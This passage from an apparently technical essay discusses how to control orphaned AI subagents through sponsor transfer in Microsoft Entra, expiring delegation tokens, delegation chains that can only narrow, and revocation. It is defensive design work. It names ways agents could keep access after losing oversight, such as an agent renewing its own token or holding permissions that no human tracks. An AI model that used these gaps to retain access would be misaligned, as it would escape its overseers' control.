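According to Microsoft, a sponsor decides whether an agent is still needed and whether it should have access, but does not need technical administrator rights. A separate owner manages the agent's credentials and settings. A group can also be a sponsor, and Microsoft gives every direct member the same rights over the agent, so the agent doesn't necessarily lose its sponsor when one person leaves.

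The transfer resembles the subreaper rule, with the organization's hierarchy in place of the process tree. Like adoption by init, it can happen silently, and Microsoft warns that it will unless the organization sets up notifications. The agent then keeps its permissions while no human is actively aware of who is responsible for it. A manager who has never heard of the agent is unlikely to withdraw its access.

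Microsoft's pages also differ on how automatic the transfer is. Microsoft's instructions for administrators list the transfer as a task they can add to a workflow for departing employees, along with emails to the manager and any other sponsors. An organization that relies on the rule should therefore test what happens when a sponsor's account closes.

The rule supports the weaker premise of the lapse argument, because it assumes that some human must always be accountable for an agent. But Microsoft fills the vacant role instead of ending the agent's access. This works for an agent with its own registered identity, but not for a subagent that an orchestrator started under the user's login, because Entra has no separate record of the subagent.

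### Credentials that expire

A harness cannot always find an orphan or stop it. Short-lived credentials limit the damage because they stop working without anybody having to act.

South and colleagues propose a delegation token, a digital document that the user signs to authorize a particular agent. It refers to two other tokens, one identifying the user and one identifying the agent. It can also state the agent's goal and limits, and it should include an expiry time or an address where services can check whether the user has revoked it. A service verifies all this before it grants access.

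Suppose A's token lasts 15 minutes and the orchestrator obtains a new one for A every 10 minutes. If the orchestrator dies, the renewals stop and A loses access within 15 minutes. This works only if the orchestrator controls the renewals. If A can renew its own token, which would be convenient for a long task, it can keep its access after the orchestrator dies.

Time is also a poor limit for a fast agent. South describes an agent that manages an advertising budget and makes hundreds of requests within seconds, so even a one-minute token allows a lot of damage. South suggests limiting the number of operations instead. This would suit the website monitor too, which needs 3,024 operations to check the site every ten minutes for three weeks. But a count does not measure harm, since a single operation can delete a column.

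Credential expiry can interrupt a subagent at a bad moment, just as SIGKILL can. If the database credentials expire partway through the migration, the subagent can't finish it or switch the website back. A second credential could last a little longer and allow only the steps needed to reach a safe point.

### Recorded chains of delegation

If A uses the user's own credentials, a service's log shows only that the user acted. South recommends tokens that name both the user who delegated the authority and the agent using it. When agents delegate to further agents, the service that the last agent calls should be able to verify the whole chain of delegation back to the user.

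Sharma and Shah say each link in such a chain should record who delegated to whom, for what, with what budget and until when, and should refer to the link above it. In their example, an agent may read one support case and write a summary of it, but may not change the case or use the external network. It has five minutes, 12,000 tokens and $1.50.

Each link can only narrow the one above it. In their notation, if *d_p* is the parent's delegation and *d_c* the child's, then:

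- Perm(*d_c*) ⊆ Perm(*d_p*): the child has no permission that the parent lacks.
- Scope(*d_c*) ⊆ Scope(*d_p*): the child can reach no data or resources outside the parent's scope.
- B(*d_c*) ≤ B_remaining(*d_p*): the child's budget is no larger than what the parent has left.
- t_end(*d_c*) ≤ t_end(*d_p*): the child's authority ends no later than the parent's.

The combined budgets of children running at the same time must not exceed the parent's remaining budget. If an orchestrator has $10 left and gives $4 to subagent A and $3 to subagent B, it can give subagent C at most $3. When the orchestrator dies, A can still spend its $4 but no more.

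The rule on end times does not by itself deal with orphans, because it checks only when each agent's authority expires, not whether the agent that granted it is still running. If the orchestrator crashes at two o'clock but its authority runs until six, A's authority can also run until six. To end A's authority sooner, the harness has to treat the crash as a reason to revoke it. Sharma and Shah's architecture is a proposal, and they report no large-scale test of it. Li and colleagues, however, found in 45 runs that current tools do not narrow a subagent's permission to write files.

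A chain also has to record limits in a form software can enforce. South and colleagues consider instructions in ordinary language too ambiguous for this and suggest translating them into precise rules. In their example, a project management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies with its interpretation of the request, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and either the first agent or the user approves it. If the first agent then dies, the second still has an approved record of what it may do.

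### Revocation

Revocation means withdrawing authority before it expires. South calls revocation largely unsolved for chains of agents. Part of the difficulty comes from how agents create narrower permissions for their subagents.

One method is token exchange, in which the orchestrator asks a central server for a restricted token for A. This takes time, but the server then has a record of A and can refuse it later. With token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, the orchestrator can restrict its own token and hand it to A without contacting a server, which is faster. However, if the user later revokes the orchestrator's access, there is no clear way to immediately revoke every token made from the orchestrator's. If the orchestrator also dies, the only record of A may be lost. Token exchange therefore seems safer for subagents that may outlive their orchestrators.

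Services can also use the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework to notify one another of security events, such as a revocation, in near real time. But a service has to support the framework and receive the message. Sharma and Shah accept that a disconnected subagent may learn of a revocation late, so they would record the longest acceptable delay for each delegation. For high-risk actions, they recommend short-lived permissions and an online check before the action.

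South distinguishes revocation from de-provisioning, the permanent removal of an agent's identity. Revoking A's current token ends its session, but if A's registration remains, someone who has compromised A may be able to use it again. De-provisioning also removes A from every list of permitted users and transfers or shuts down anything it owns, such as a rented cloud machine. De-provisioning makes sense for an agent that has finished or is under attack, but is premature for an orphan that the user may want to adopt.

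Sharma and Shah require revocation to stop new delegated work and to define what happens to operations already in progress. If a subagent is orphaned during a migration, the harness could first revoke its permissions to start subagents and to delete the old column. It could revoke write access to the new columns once the subagent reaches a safe point or the grace period ends.
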